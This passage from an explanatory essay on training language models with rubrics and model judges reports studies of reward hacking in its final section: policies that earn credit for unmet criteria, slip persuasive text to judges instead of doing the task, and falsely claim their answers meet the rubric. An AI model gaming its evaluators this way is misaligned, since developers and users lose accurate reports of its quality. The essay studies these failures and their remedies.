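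Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar division, with rule-based rewards where a solution can be verified and language-model judges for general tasks. The judges follow "Kimi's internal value criteria", which include helpfulness, relevance, an appropriate level of detail and attractive design.

Neither Chinese laboratory's description says how much of the training uses each kind of reward, and two laboratories can't represent the whole industry. OpenAI was still using thumbs-up ratings from users in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Anthropic has a written constitution for Claude, and reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was its first model to criticise the constitution's rule on hard constraints. That shows the model can discuss the text, but it doesn't show how Anthropic computes its rewards.

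Automatic checks avoid the problems of comparisons only for the part of the work they check. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues point out that rewarding a correct final answer can encourage a model to guess, or to invent the reasoning that supposedly led to that answer.

### Reasons, pass marks and disagreement

Written principles help most by supplying the reasons that comparisons leave out. A principle can state, for instance, that accuracy counts and layout doesn't. A judge can still misapply the principle, and R-Align tested judges and found that they often reach the right verdict for a wrong reason.

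Rubrics also supply the zero point that comparisons lack. A score of 0 means the answer meets none of the criteria, and a developer can require a minimum score before the policy answers. A judge can also score an answer without comparing it to another. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers tested judges that saw only one answer per question. With extra computation, their best judge performed about as well as the best public models.

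This doesn't put every prompt on the same scale, since 0.8 on a demanding rubric may be better than 1 on an easy one. Answers can also all reach the maximum score. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that at one point in training, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of prompts. On those prompts, only other parts of the reward, such as length penalties, could favor one answer over another.

People still disagree when principles are written down, but someone has to decide openly how to handle the disagreement. In the Pell Grant example, a developer could write a principle that gives weight to a minority's urgent needs, and critics could read it and object. But the developer still has to know that the minority exists and decide how much its needs should count.

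### Who interprets the principle

The best argument for written principles is that a judge can apply them to answers nobody has compared, and people can inspect and amend the text. Yu and colleagues found that the wording of the principles affects the scores. Their judge got 82.5% of RM-Bench's hard pairs right when told to consider only correctness, and did much worse when told to weigh length and correctness equally.

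A common objection is that written principles can be read in more than one way. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, develops this point by comparing language models with court judges. A judge starts from statutes and constitutions, then looks for patterns in earlier cases. If several readings fit those cases equally well, she has to choose between them by appealing to justice, policy or principle. Caputo sees training data as a model's precedents, and asks whether anyone can specify in advance how the model should act in truly new situations. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued that this is difficult because lawmakers can't foresee all the facts and haven't fully settled their own aims.

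In this analogy, a set of comparisons is a record of verdicts without the judges' opinions, and a new principle is a statute that no court has applied. Caputo argues for combining rules with cases. He draws on Ronald Dworkin, who argued that judges interpret the law in light of principles, and Cass Sunstein, who describes legal reasoning as analogy from earlier cases. For a reward model, this might mean attaching decided examples, with reasons, to each principle. The examples would narrow the judge's discretion but not remove it, because the judge would still have to decide which example a new case resembles.

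Yu and colleagues' experiments show how much a principle can leave for the judge to decide. Telling their judge that good answers are "accurate and detailed" sometimes gave worse results on the hard pairs than telling it only that good responses are preferred. The longer instruction named two aims without ranking them, so the judge had to weigh them itself. The best results came from adding rules for conflicts, such as preferring a correct, concise answer to an incorrect, detailed one.

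Strong judges can also weigh the same qualities differently. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares a model's science answers before and after training on rubrics, which made them more complete but less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 pairs. Of the answers it preferred, 0–1% of those from the trained model passed a test for avoiding redundancy, compared with 35–42% of those from the untrained model. Another judge, GPT-5.6-luna, did not rate the extra completeness as worth the length.

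Written principles therefore leave the judge to fill some of the gaps that the reward model's base model would otherwise fill. Wang and colleagues call the resulting target a compression of "another model's approximation" of human values. The risk is greater when one model both writes and judges, as at DeepSeek, because it may miss the same errors in both roles. But a developer who cares how "freedom" ranks against "love" can write that down and check whether the judge complies, which isn't possible with a fitted score because there is no text to check it against.

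### How policies exploit judges and rubrics

A policy trained on rubrics can raise its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI trained a small Qwen policy on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge or a strong one. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

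The table shows how much of the newly earned credit, measured every 25 training steps, went to criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a required point without stating it, or discussed the right topic without making the required claim. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

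A stronger judge can't fix a rubric that omits something important. When the panel's three models used the rubrics, on 85.8% of the medical prompts they preferred the policy trained with the strong judge. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original, untrained policy on 78.4% of the prompts. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

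The likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in a sample of these rubrics rewarded answers for containing something, like the first version of the Lisbon criterion. Only 8.6% went to avoiding faults or getting facts right. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that this imbalance is the cause, and that they trained each policy only once. The verdicts without rubrics also came from language models, which may have their own biases about length, but all three models agreed on the direction of the changes.

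The team also found a way to estimate when to stop training without consulting a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrank as the policy learned to meet the rubric unaided. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising long after that point.

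Reasoning judges resist ordinary overoptimisation better, but policies can learn to deceive them too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores as true quality and trained smaller judges to imitate them. Training against judges that gave only a score led to overoptimisation, and giving these judges rubrics didn't solve the problem. Policies trained with reasoning judges, by contrast, earned very high scores from GPT-OSS-120B.

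When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to avoid the task and add text that persuaded the judge to approve, even though the judge's instructions were designed to guard against such tricks. The tricks also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On a creative writing benchmark where GPT-4.1 was the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A company relying on either judge would have concluded that the policies had improved greatly.

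*OPD Before RL* reports a simpler version of the same behaviour. As training went on, the model increasingly claimed in its answers that they satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. The researchers then had a judge quote supporting text from the answer for each criterion and instructed it not to reward such claims alone.

Other remedies change the training or the rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to see when a policy starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* randomly omits some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that such methods do not fix faults in the rubric itself, and tries to fix those before training starts.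 Rubric writers can add more penalties, but Mahmoud and colleagues note that listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead.
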